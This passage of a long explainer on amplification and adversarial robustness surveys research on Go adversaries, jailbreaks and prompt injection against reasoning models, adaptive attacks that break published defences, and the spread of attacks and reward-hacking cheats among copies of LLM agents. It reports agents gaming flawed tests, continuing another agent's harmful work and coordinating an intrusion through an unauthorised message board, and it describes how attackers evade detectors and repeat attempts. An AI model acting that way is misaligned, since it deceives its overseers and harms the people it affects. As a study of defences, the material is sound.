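In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun including positions from the attack in its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which they alternately trained an adversary and a defender. They also built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They then trained new adversaries against each resulting program.

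The table shows how often the adversaries won. A visit adds one position to the search tree. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by a recent KataGo network at 64 visits per move.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
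| After nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search clearly helped the 2022 network, but increasing it from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times the work, raised KataGo's share of wins only from 2.7 to 28 percent. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The same adversary played throughout, using 600 visits per move. The two highest settings were tested in only 50 games each, so the drop in the adversary's win rate from 82 to 72 percent could be chance, but the drop from 97.3 percent is too large for that.

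After the nine rounds of training, search worked much better against the newly trained adversary. An eightfold increase in visits cut the adversary's wins from 81 to 4 percent. Training this adversary took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender. Training the last adversary from the nine rounds took 26 percent, and that adversary still won 42 percent of its games against a far deeper search. So search can defeat an exploit that took little computing power to find, but leave in place one that took more. The attacker then needs somewhat more computing power, but the increase is far from proportional to the defender's extra work.

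The training results also give defenders some reason for hope. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a network against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. But each round repairs a weakness that an adversary has already found, and Christiano wanted a method that also removes weaknesses nobody has found.

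How closely Go resembles iterated amplification is open to dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo has a clear outside measure of success, because the rules determine who won. Without such a measure, he argued, repeating the process can take an agent only as far as it would get by thinking for longer. Christiano accepted this limit, but believed that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough answers. If Yudkowsky is right, the Go results are worrying, because the exploit survived even though training used perfect information about who won each game. Amateur players, however, easily handle the positions that defeat KataGo, so a group of people wouldn't have its blind spot, though they would have others.

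### More thinking time for a language model

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. This is a looser analogy to a group of copies, because each step takes the earlier steps as input, and usually the attacker's text as well. But it tests the same idea, that more runs of the same network can catch a mistake that a quick answer would make.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models could think. They did not train the models against the attacks. On many tasks with a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem accompanied by text meant to change the result, the attacker's success rate approached zero as thinking time grew, though stronger attacks required more thinking to resist. It also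 fell to zero in most settings where a model browsed a web page containing hostile instructions.

More thinking didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. For requests that might help someone do harm, an automated attacker that learned from its failures could usually reword the request and get a useful answer within a few attempts, however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to unclear boundaries, since some of the reworded requests no longer clearly broke the model's rules. They concluded that more thinking helps a model apply a rule it already knows, but doesn't supply a missing rule or teach the model to tell instructions from data.

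Forty people also tried to break o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per successful attack roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest. This is one of the few experiments that come close to measuring the attacker's work, which is what Christiano cared about. But the three levels in between all required about 16 attempts, so the gains did not compound steadily. Each average also comes from only 20 successful prompts.

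The number of attempts also doesn't fully measure the attacker's effort, because an attacker can submit a promising prompt many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that models that seem robust in ordinary tests can become much less robust under repeated sampling. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attack could also succeed by getting a model to think less, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

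Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models. They varied the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With more reasoning, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 percent. Harmful requests were again an exception, with almost no change. These tests used fixed collections of attacks, so they don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapted to the longer reasoning.

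Their main criticism concerns who can see the reasoning. If an attacker wins whenever a secret or a forbidden instruction appears anywhere in the working, then every extra token is another chance to fail. With a risk of at least r per token, the chance of a failure somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − r)ᴸ.

If the risk of failure is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. In the experiments, one model's score for resisting planted instructions fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent when the researchers counted what appeared in its reasoning. What appears there does not always do harm, and hiding the reasoning avoids many of the problems. But a model that uses tools while it reasons can act on a bad intermediate step before it reaches a sensible conclusion.

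The benefit also depends on the model doing the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a model that reads both images and text, and found that longer reasoning added little protection against manipulated images. After the researchers trained the image-reading part to resist such manipulation, longer reasoning added a good deal of protection. If the network misreads an image, all later reasoning relies on that misreading. The result fits Christiano's requirement that the starting agent already be reasonably secure.

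More reasoning also protects newer models unevenly. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested one attack on several models at different levels of reasoning effort. More than 1,600 tokens of reasoning reduced the attack's success rate against Google's Gemma 4 26B only from 98.8 to 76.3 percent, and several other models gained less or became easier to attack. OpenAI's models did much better with more reasoning, although the attack still sometimes worked on GPT-5. OpenAI trains its models to reason about its safety rules, so their advantage may come from this training as well as from longer reasoning.

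### Defences that failed once the attacker adapted

Most of these tests held part of the attack fixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, with an attack chosen to suit each one. The automated attackers proposed inputs, observed the results and used them to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break some of the defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

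Some of the defences resemble small aggregates. One common design adds a second model, called a detector, that looks for signs of an attack, so the attacker has to fool both models with one input. The automated attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of the four detectors and 71 percent against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several safeguards didn't solve the problem either, though detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

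A defence called MELON is closer to the case the voting proof leaves open. It runs the same model twice on the same outside material, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless substitute. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON treats the outside material as the cause and raises an alarm. The copies receive different inputs, and the rule compares their actions instead of counting votes. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76 percent of the time, because some hostile inputs happened to work only in the real run. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the success rate rose to 95 percent.

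Plain copying fails because one input misleads every copy. MELON uses this correlation to detect attacks, raising an alarm when every copy is misled. The adaptive attacker responded by searching for inputs that misled only one copy. Changing the combining rule changed which inputs counted as attacks, but it didn't make them rare enough to stop the search.

People remained better attackers than the automated methods. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still be easy for a person to break.

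Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence would break, without measuring how much work it took. Their results therefore don't rule out that some of the defences may have made attacks take several times more work. That would matter little in ordinary security, and the researchers argue that a defence which falls to a day's work on a cluster of processors shouldn't count as secure. In Christiano's scheme, though, a defence that turned an hour's work into a day's would be an excellent first round. The next round would then have to achieve a similar gain against an attacker who had already adapted to the first.

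## How one misled copy misleads the others

An attack doesn't have to reach every copy directly. Groups of agents often divide up the reading, so a hostile web page may reach only one of them. If the copies vote without talking, the attacker gains only one vote, but if they talk first, the others read the misled copy's answer, which can mislead them too.

Suppose one of eleven copies has been misled by the hostile page. If the copies vote without communicating, the other ten outvote it. But suppose it first sends them its argument, which convinces each of them with probability b. The majority then goes wrong if at least five of the ten are convinced. This is almost certain if b is 0.9, and it happens 37 percent of the time if b is 0.4.

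Talking also has benefits, since a copy that spots the trick can warn the rest, and Christiano's three-agent scheme relies on such discussion. But links between agents also carry mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyses this tradeoff in a simple model where each agent takes a majority vote over its own opinion and its neighbours' opinions. If 32 agents are each independently right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90 percent of the time. If a mistake passes along each link with a probability above one in sixteen, every network that meets this accuracy target also lets mistakes multiply. Copies tend to make the same errors, so an extra link adds less accuracy than it would for these independent agents, while carrying the same risk.

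A silent vote also requires that the copies can't communicate. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, puts supposedly separate agents on a shared network by default, and the researchers were able to pass data from one agent to another. They also discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board, and nobody has established how so many agents found it.

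The same researchers tested whether agents would continue harmful work already under way. In normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions 0 to 5 percent of the time. When they inherited a half-finished task in which another agent had started doing something harmful, they continued the harm 40 to 95 percent of the time. When asked directly to do the same harm, they complied 5 to 45 percentage points less often. So a copy that would refuse an attacker may still continue the work of another copy that has accepted the attacker's plan.

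### The threshold for spread

If each misled copy messages c fresh copies, and each message succeeds with probability b, then one misled copy misleads bc others on average. Round n adds an average of (bc)ⁿ new cases. The failure grows if bc is above one and dies out if bc is below one.

With c = 2 and b = 0.9, the tenth round adds about 357 misled copies. If b falls to 0.4, the tenth round adds about 0.1, and all rounds together mislead only about four copies beyond the first. Cutting b by a little more than half makes the tenth round over 3,000 times smaller.

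These are averages, and even when b is 0.9, the chain has about a 1 percent chance of breaking early. Growth also can't continue forever in a finite group. In the attacks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the number of others each infected agent infected fell below one as uninfected agents ran out. The spread was also very uneven, with the three most infectious agents directly infecting 19, 16 and 12 others.

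Whether agents are identical matters because b depends on the reader. A message that works on one copy has nearly the same b for the others, varying only with what each has already read or been asked to do. A group could instead contain ten kinds of agent in equal numbers, with the message working on only one kind, again with b at 0.9. A misled agent that messages two members at random would then mislead 0.18 others on average instead of 1.8, and the spread would die out.

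Real models can differ widely in how readily they copy another model's cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models against a flawed test until they learned to cheat on programming problems, then showed their code to fourteen models. After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Some of the weaker models may have had low rates because they couldn't carry out the cheat, rather than because of good judgement.

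By contrast, Niu and colleagues planted a false claim in one of six copies of grok-4.3. Each copy had its own source of information with a stated reliability. In all 420 decisions, the copies followed the same rule, accepting the claim only if it came with a higher stated reliability than their own source. Whether the first copy passed the claim directly to two, four or five others, a third of them accepted it, so the average number it misled rose from 0.67 to 1.67. The researchers acknowledge that this was mostly a test of following instructions, but it illustrates how copies with different evidence can reach different answers by the same reasoning.

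### An image that spread through a simulated population

The best-known demonstration of an attack spreading between copies is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated up to a million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. The agents chatted in random pairs. In each chat, one agent picked an image from its memory and sent it to the other with a question, and the other stored the image. The researchers subtly altered an image so that agents would nearly always pick it and would then produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. The memory system copied the image from agent to agent, so no agent had to decide to spread it.

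In a population of 256 agents, the researchers placed the image in one agent's memory, and by round 24 more than 99 percent of the agents had produced the harmful sentence. Ordinary text instructions to spread harmful content infected no agents. To save computation in the million-agent run, the researchers started with the image in 1,024 agents, and it reached nearly all the others within 27 to 31 rounds.

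Their equations give the same threshold as before. Let β be the chance that an infected agent infects its partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in each round. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them, so it infects β/(2γ) others while most of the population is still healthy. The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, it spreads until the infected share of the population levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. The time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the population. If transmission is certain and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

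Gu and colleagues also infected nearly all of a population split evenly between two models. They had designed the image to work on both, so the result doesn't contradict the point about identity. But it means an attacker who knows which models are present can try to raise b for all of them.

### Imitating a teammate's cheat

Bad behaviour can also spread without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete properly.

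When the agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams shared a record of each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped surprisingly little. In one experiment, another copy of the same model reviewed the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated anyway. If all 59 were imitating what they had read, b was about 0.34, so bc is just above one when three fresh copies can see a rejected cheat. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96 to 68 percent.

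In the review experiment, the reviewers recognised almost every cheat, while a third of the workers, running the same model, went on to cheat. This is encouraging because it shows that copies with different jobs don't necessarily fail together, even when they read the same code.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But most of the early cheats must have started independently rather than by imitation, because the initial 11 percent amounts to about 20 agents per network, far more than the planted cheater's six neighbours. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14 percent,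 which suggests one reason. On a second problem, no agents cheated.

The results again depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results probably understate what an attacker could do, because nobody had designed the cheats to spread.

### Selection for whatever spreads

Christiano worried that a version of this problem could arise without an attacker or a badly behaved copy at the start. Corrigible copies in a group pass ideas and habits to one another, and the ideas and habits that spread best become more common. He thought this selection might eventually produce patterns that pursue their own goals and resist correction, even though every copy meant well.

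Hu and colleagues observed a mild form of this selection in chains of agents. Each agent saw the previous agent's code only if that code had passed the flawed test. The original cheater took part only in the first step. On hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more at later steps in some chains, and the comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive, though nobody was trying to improve them.

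The researchers' formula shows why hard problems were worse. While cheats are still rare, the growth factor is the number of examples each agent sees, times the chance that a single cheating example makes it cheat, divided by its chance of solving the problem without one. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, and the full set of problems generally produced enough honest solutions for cheating to fade.

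In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise messages, kept those that spread best from agent to agent, and repeated the process. The agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation afterwards, but kept their files. If a message infects a new agent with probability p per meeting, it tends to spread once each agent meets more than 1/p others.

Some messages kept spreading while their content changed. One first advocated rights for AI systems, but after several steps only its practice of recording and encouraging the next agent remained. The selection process also favoured messages that included instructions to copy them word for word. This fits Christiano's description of selection, though the messages were nothing like the powerful optimisers he feared, and harmful ones generally spread less well than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused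 to spread messages that involved carrying out an action, even when they were in its own standing instructions.

### Ways to contain it

Defenders can lower b by making copies harder to convince, or lower c by keeping bad output away from them. A rejection label only lowers b. Hu and colleagues tested separate verifiers that decided whether to release code. All of them reduced the number of cheats that got through, some almost to zero, but they also blocked some genuine solutions.

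Warnings work best when they come early. In Vaid's teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did so if the record had already marked it as accepted. Papadopoulos and colleagues almost completely stopped self-spreading ideas by adding a short warning about them to the agents' standing instructions. The warning still worked when they evolved new messages to defeat it, and warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the message. However, their search for new messages was fairly simple, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong until someone searched harder for attacks.

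An earlier defence against attacks like the one in *Agent Smith* released a second image that spread even faster than the harmful one. This suppressed the harmful behaviour, but agents then kept picking the second image whatever they were discussing. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, instead had each agent simulate its next conversations in several different roles. A healthy agent picks varied images, while an infected one keeps picking the same image, which the agent can then find and delete. This lowered the peak share of agents ever infected from over 95 percent to below 5.47 percent. An attacker could try to evade the check with an image that agents pick less often, but that image would also spread more slowly.

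Christiano hoped to contain harmful patterns by applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups. If a bad pattern takes over one isolated group by chance, the other groups can outvote it. But if a particular question reliably produces the pattern, the pattern will appear in every group of the same copies, so the independence objection applies to groups too. Christiano thought the problem could probably be solved, but he found it confusing and said the main thing missing was a way to analyse it.

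## Randomising the agent or its input

Voting fails against an attacker because some inputs have a p(x) close to one. If a defender could bring p(x) below one half for every input, a large enough vote would remove the remaining failures, no matter who chose the input. For example, if p(x) never exceeds 0.4, a majority vote of 101 copies fails at most about 2 percent of the time, and a vote of 1,001 copies practically never fails.

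Randomness can help because an attacker can't prepare for a choice that hasn't been made yet, but only if that choice affects whether the attack works. Language models already sample their words at random, and this alone isn't enough. If an argument misleads a model in 99 samples out of 100, the sampling mostly varies the wording of the bad answers.

### Random wording and the magic phrase

Christiano applied the idea to an imaginary agent that fails whenever it meets the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, the agent fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. If the letters arrive one at a time, the agent may be fine until it reaches "not playing so". It then imagines a few possible endings, one of which completes the phrase, and fails.

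The copies don't know that the phrase is dangerous, so they can't avoid it on purpose. Meta-execution can split up the input so that no copy reads the phrase there, but the copies also write messages to one another, and one of them might write the phrase. Christiano proposes that the copies be sceptical of the input and vary their wording at random. One copy might write that a man "had no card game going", and another that he "wasn't at his game of patience". The attacker then can't just include the phrase in the input, but has to create a situation in which the copies will probably write it themselves, even though they are trying to be unpredictable.

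This helps less the more often the copies have to express the thought. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways to put it, and one of them is the magic phrase. If the attacker can make the copies express the thought ten times, the chance of failure is about 1 percent, which voting can reduce. After about 700 times, the chance passes one half, and voting increases it. Christiano acknowledged that the phrase becomes more likely to appear somewhere as the computation grows. He wanted only to rule out attacks that succeed with significant probability, and to leave the rest to reliability amplification.

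The argument works only if the phrase is unusual. If an agent fails on the words "one more", ordinary work will soon produce them, no matter how randomly the copies write. Christiano thought it fair to give up in that case, because the starting agent was not secure enough.

The copies must also be free to rephrase. They have little freedom if the task is to quote a contract, copy a line of code or spell a name, and an attacker can choose such a task. More importantly, rewording preserves meaning, so a misleading argument stays misleading. Christiano accepted that no way of handling individual words would protect against such an argument. For questions that rest on intuition, he suggested asking about many random variants with the details changed. This would catch an error that depends on a particular wording, but if the intuition itself is wrong, every variant will produce the same error.

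### A secret choice between agents

A defender with several different agents can pick one at random after the attacker has chosen an input. Suppose there are two agents, and the attacker has one input that breaks the first and another that breaks the second, but none that breaks both. The attacker then has to guess which agent the defender will pick, so any attack succeeds at most half the time. Picking at random doesn't help if a single input breaks both agents.

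In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) turned this into an exact condition. They study classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photos into categories, and an attacker who can alter each photo slightly. The attacker knows everything about the system except which classifier the defender will draw. For a given photo, let V be the probability that the defender draws a classifier that some alteration would fool. Let M be the highest probability that any single alteration has of fooling the drawn classifier. They call V − M the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

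The attacker has to commit to one alteration, so the attack succeeds with probability M. Averaging over photos gives

risk of the random choice = average risk of the classifiers − average gap,

where risk means the attacker's rate of success. For two equally likely classifiers that are both breakable but share no weak input, V is 1, M is one half, and the gap is one half. For identical copies the gap is zero, because an alteration that fools one fools them all. In this setting, the independence objection to plain copying is the case of a zero gap.

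The gap can be any size when the agents differ. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite set of classifiers in which each can be fooled by some alteration, but no alteration fools more than one. An attacker who knew which classifier the defender had drawn would always succeed, while an attacker facing a random draw would have zero probability of success. The gap is zero if the classifiers differ only in how strictly they apply the same test, because an alteration that fools the most resistant one also fools the others.

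A positive gap isn't enough either, because mixing means sometimes using the weaker agent. If attacks succeed against one agent 30 percent of the time and against another 50 percent, the average for an equal mixture is 40 percent before subtracting the gap. The gap must therefore exceed ten percentage points for the mixture to beat the better agent alone.

For yes-or-no decisions, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that some fixed rule always does at least as well as picking a classifier at random. The rule adds up the probabilities of picking each classifier that answers yes, and answers yes if the total is above a suitable threshold. Suppose two checkers decide whether to approve an output, and an attacker can fool either one but never both at once. In 80 percent of attacks, the attacker wants to get a bad output approved, and in the rest, to get a good one blocked. Requiring both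 checkers to approve stops every attack of the first kind and none of the second, so 20 percent of attacks succeed. Picking one checker at random lets half of them succeed.

This theorem fails for three or more categories. For example, an attacker might be able to turn any two of three photos, each from a different category, into the same blurred image. A fixed classifier has to give each blurred image a single label. It protects a photo only if it gives that photo's label to both of the blurred images the photo can become, and those images then fool it on the other two photos. The attacker therefore succeeds on at least two of the three. A classifier that picks at random between the two plausible labels limits the attacker's success rate to one half. Earlier theory gave little guidance on such cases. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia,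 Sammut and colleagues, 2025) begins to analyse them with graph theory.

A random draw also takes less compute than a vote, because only one agent has to run. If three agents share no weak inputs, a majority vote of all three is always right, while a random draw can fail a third of the time on an input that is weak for one of them.

### A theorem that mixing always helps, and a better attack

The best-known argument for random choice is a proof by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does strictly better. Their proof concerns yes-or-no decisions, so it seems to contradict the theorem about thresholds.

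The two results assume different attackers. In Pinot and colleagues' model, the attacker incurs a penalty for altering an input. In the simplest version, the penalty is a fixed λ per input, on a scale where certain success is worth 1. The second classifier in the mixture reverses the first one's decisions on inputs near the decision boundary. The defender uses the first classifier with probability α, which is greater than both λ and 1 − λ. An alteration that fools only the second classifier succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than λ, so the attacker has no reason to make it. An alteration that fools only the first may still be worthwhile, but it now succeeds with probability α instead of every time.

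The advantage therefore comes from the penalty on the attacker. If λ is 0.1, the defender has to use the first classifier more than 90 percent of the time, and as λ approaches zero, so does the share left for any other classifier. The attackers that worried Christiano, such as an AI system's own optimisation, can make a huge number of attempts with almost no penalty for each. The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise.

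Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. They trained the first on photos that an attack had altered, a standard defence called adversarial training. They trained the second on photos altered to fool the first, and used it 20 percent of the time. Under an attack that accounted for these probabilities, the mixture labelled 55 percent of photos correctly, against 42 percent for a single classifier with adversarial training.

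Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a flaw in the attack, which repeatedly adjusts the photo in whatever direction most increases the two classifiers' average error score. Because this direction is a compromise, a small alteration along it may fool neither classifier, even if an alteration aimed at one of them would have worked. Restarting the attack from ten random points didn't fix the problem, and the mixture's measured accuracy went up slightly.

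Their own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each classifier, it adds a step that should fool it, and keeps the step only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. On one pair of small networks, the old attack left the mixture 61.1 percent accurate. The new attack cut this to 40.7 percent, below the 45.7 percent the first network achieved alone. The mixture also did worse than the single network for all five network designs and all four image collections they tried. When they varied the mixing probability, the best choice was to use the first network every time.

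Another of their experiments is closer to the case of agents with no shared weak input. It used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87 percent of the alterations designed for another, but none of those designed for itself. If no alteration could fool two networks at once, a random choice among the three would be right at least about two thirds of the time. The random choice was right 43 percent of the time under the old attack and 15 percent under the new one. At 15 percent, the average alteration fools about two and a half of the three networks. The networks shared many weak inputs, but an attacker who designed alterations for one network at a time rarely found them.

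These experiments don't contradict the theorem about the gap. They show that it is hard to build agents with a real gap, and that a weak attack can easily make the gap look larger than it is. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) goes on to derive conditions under which choosing randomly among classifiers is useful.

### Adding noise to the input

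A defender with only one agent can randomise what the agent sees. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a defence for image classifiers that enlarges each image by a random amount and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. This tends to defeat attacks that depend on exact pixel positions. The paper considers an attacker who optimises against many of these random patterns, but dismisses the attack as computationally impossible.

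There are about 12,500 combinations of size and position, but the attacker doesn't have to try them all, because a random sample is enough to estimate how well an altered image works on average. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that broke the defence this way. The attack changed the image step by step to increase the image's average success over randomly chosen combinations.

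The same approach works against any randomised system that the attacker can run privately. The attacker makes new random draws, measures how often a candidate input succeeds, and improves the input until it succeeds on most draws. The defender can keep the next draw secret, but an input that works on most draws will probably work on that one too.

Randomised smoothing is a stronger version of the defence. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and takes the majority label. If an attacker alters the image only slightly, its noisy copies look almost the same as those of the original, so the share of wrong votes can't change much. If 10 percent of the noisy copies of a genuine image get the wrong label, for example, one can prove that the share stays below one half for every image within a certain distance of it. That achieves the aim of this approach, but only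 for small changes to inputs that the classifier already handles well. An argument that persuades its reader to commit sabotage isn't usually a small change to a harmless one.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applied the idea to language models. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them, then takes a majority vote on whether the prompt has tricked the model into giving a forbidden response. This worked well against a kind of attack prominent at the time, which added a string of gibberish found by automated search, because such strings often stop working after a few characters change. The method offers much less protection against the fluent attacks that people and language models can write, because a persuasive request in plain English is still readable with a few typing errors.

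Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, asked whether these defences need to be random. They took three defences for image classifiers and made each one reuse the same noise every time. With randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once they used about five noisy copies, far fewer than the usual 100. The second defence adds noise to the image and then uses a model to make it more realistic. Its fixed and random versions also performed almost identically.

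The third, DiffPure, removes the noise with an image-generating model. The random version labelled 88 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 67 percent for the version with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised accuracy to 83 percent, and using three matched the fully random version.

So most of the protection came from averaging over inputs near the image or from cleaning the image up, and a fixed procedure can do both. It is still puzzling that the attack did no better against fixed noise, since an attacker who knows the exact noise should have an easier task, and fixing the noise invalidates the proof behind randomised smoothing. The researchers mainly used one kind of attack, so a method designed to exploit the fixed noise might do better.

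### Trying the same input again

Randomness can also help an attacker who only needs to succeed once. A fixed system always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating the input achieves nothing. But if an input works against a randomised system 1 percent of the time and the attacker submits it 300 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

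An experiment with randomised smoothing measured the effect by classifying 100,000 noisy versions of each test photo. With the usual 100 noisy copies per decision, the random and fixed versions had similar accuracy on a first attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became steadily more likely to make at least one mistake, while the fixed version's chance of a mistake stayed the same.

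This comparison assumes that the attacker resubmits one input unchanged. An attacker who varies the input can also break a fixed system through repeated attempts, and any input that works against it once will work every time. Against the random system, an input that has worked once may still fail 99 times out of 100. Randomness therefore helps an attacker who wants a single leaked password, but hinders one who needs the system to misbehave reliably.

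Voting makes repeated attempts much less useful when p(x) is small. A vote of eleven copies reduces the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts from 95 percent to less than one in a million.

Limiting the number of attempts also works best when p(x) is small. Five attempts at 1 percent each give the attacker about a 5 percent chance. The defender has to notice failed attempts and link them to the same attacker, since 60 accounts with five attempts each again add up to 300 attempts. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker with a copy of the system from using a million private runs to raise an input's success rate from 1 to 60 percent, after which the attacker will probably need only one or two of the five attempts.

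If the attacker can't run the system privately, randomness offers some protection, because each response is only a noisy sign of whether the last change helped. The same noise makes the defender's own tests harder. Lucas and colleagues recommend fixed defences where possible, partly because a tester can search them by brute force. They demonstrated this on a fixed defence that an earlier attack had broken, trying a grid of small alterations to each photo along a few directions. This found 95 percent of the photos that any of their methods could break, while one run of a standard attack found 63 percent. On an undefended network the standard attack found 92 percent, so the defence had hidden some weaknesses from the attack without removing them.

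Randomness affects a training process differently. An agent that learns from approval receives many ratings, so it learns to produce whatever scores well on average over the overseer's random choices. The overseer can't limit the number of attempts, because training consists of repeated attempts. But a secret choice between judges can still help. Suppose the overseer picks one of two judges at random and no output fools both. A deceptive output then earns approval at most half the time, while a good one earns it nearly every time, so training will favour the good output if the agent can produce it. If the question is too hard for the agent, training will favour deception, because approval half the time is still better than none.

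### Hiding the question among random ones

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a method that uses randomness to leave the attacker no good input to choose. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises their work, which concerns programs meant to compute a known kind of mathematical function. If such a program is right on most inputs, their method can make it reliable on every input.

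The simplest case is a linear function f, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Let P be a program that computes f but makes some errors. To find f(x), the user picks a random number r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and calculates

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both answers are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x).

For example, let f multiply a number by 7 and keep the last two digits. Suppose the program is right on 99 of the 100 possible inputs, but gives 0 for 13, where the right answer is 91. An attacker who knows this will always ask about 13. The user picks r at random, say 58, and runs the program on 13 + 58 = 71 and on 58. The answers are 97 and 6, and their difference is 91, the correct answer. The user runs the program on 13 only if r is 0 or 13, so the method fails 2 times in 100.

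Both r and x + r are equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, because r is random and the arithmetic wraps around after 99. If a program errs on 1 percent of inputs, each of the two runs has a 1 percent chance of error, so the chance that either errs is at most 2 percent, whatever x is. A vote of three, with a new r each time, fails at most about 0.12 percent of the time, and a vote of eleven fails less than once in 30 million. Even with 300 attempts against the vote of eleven, the chance that any succeeds is less than one in 100,000.

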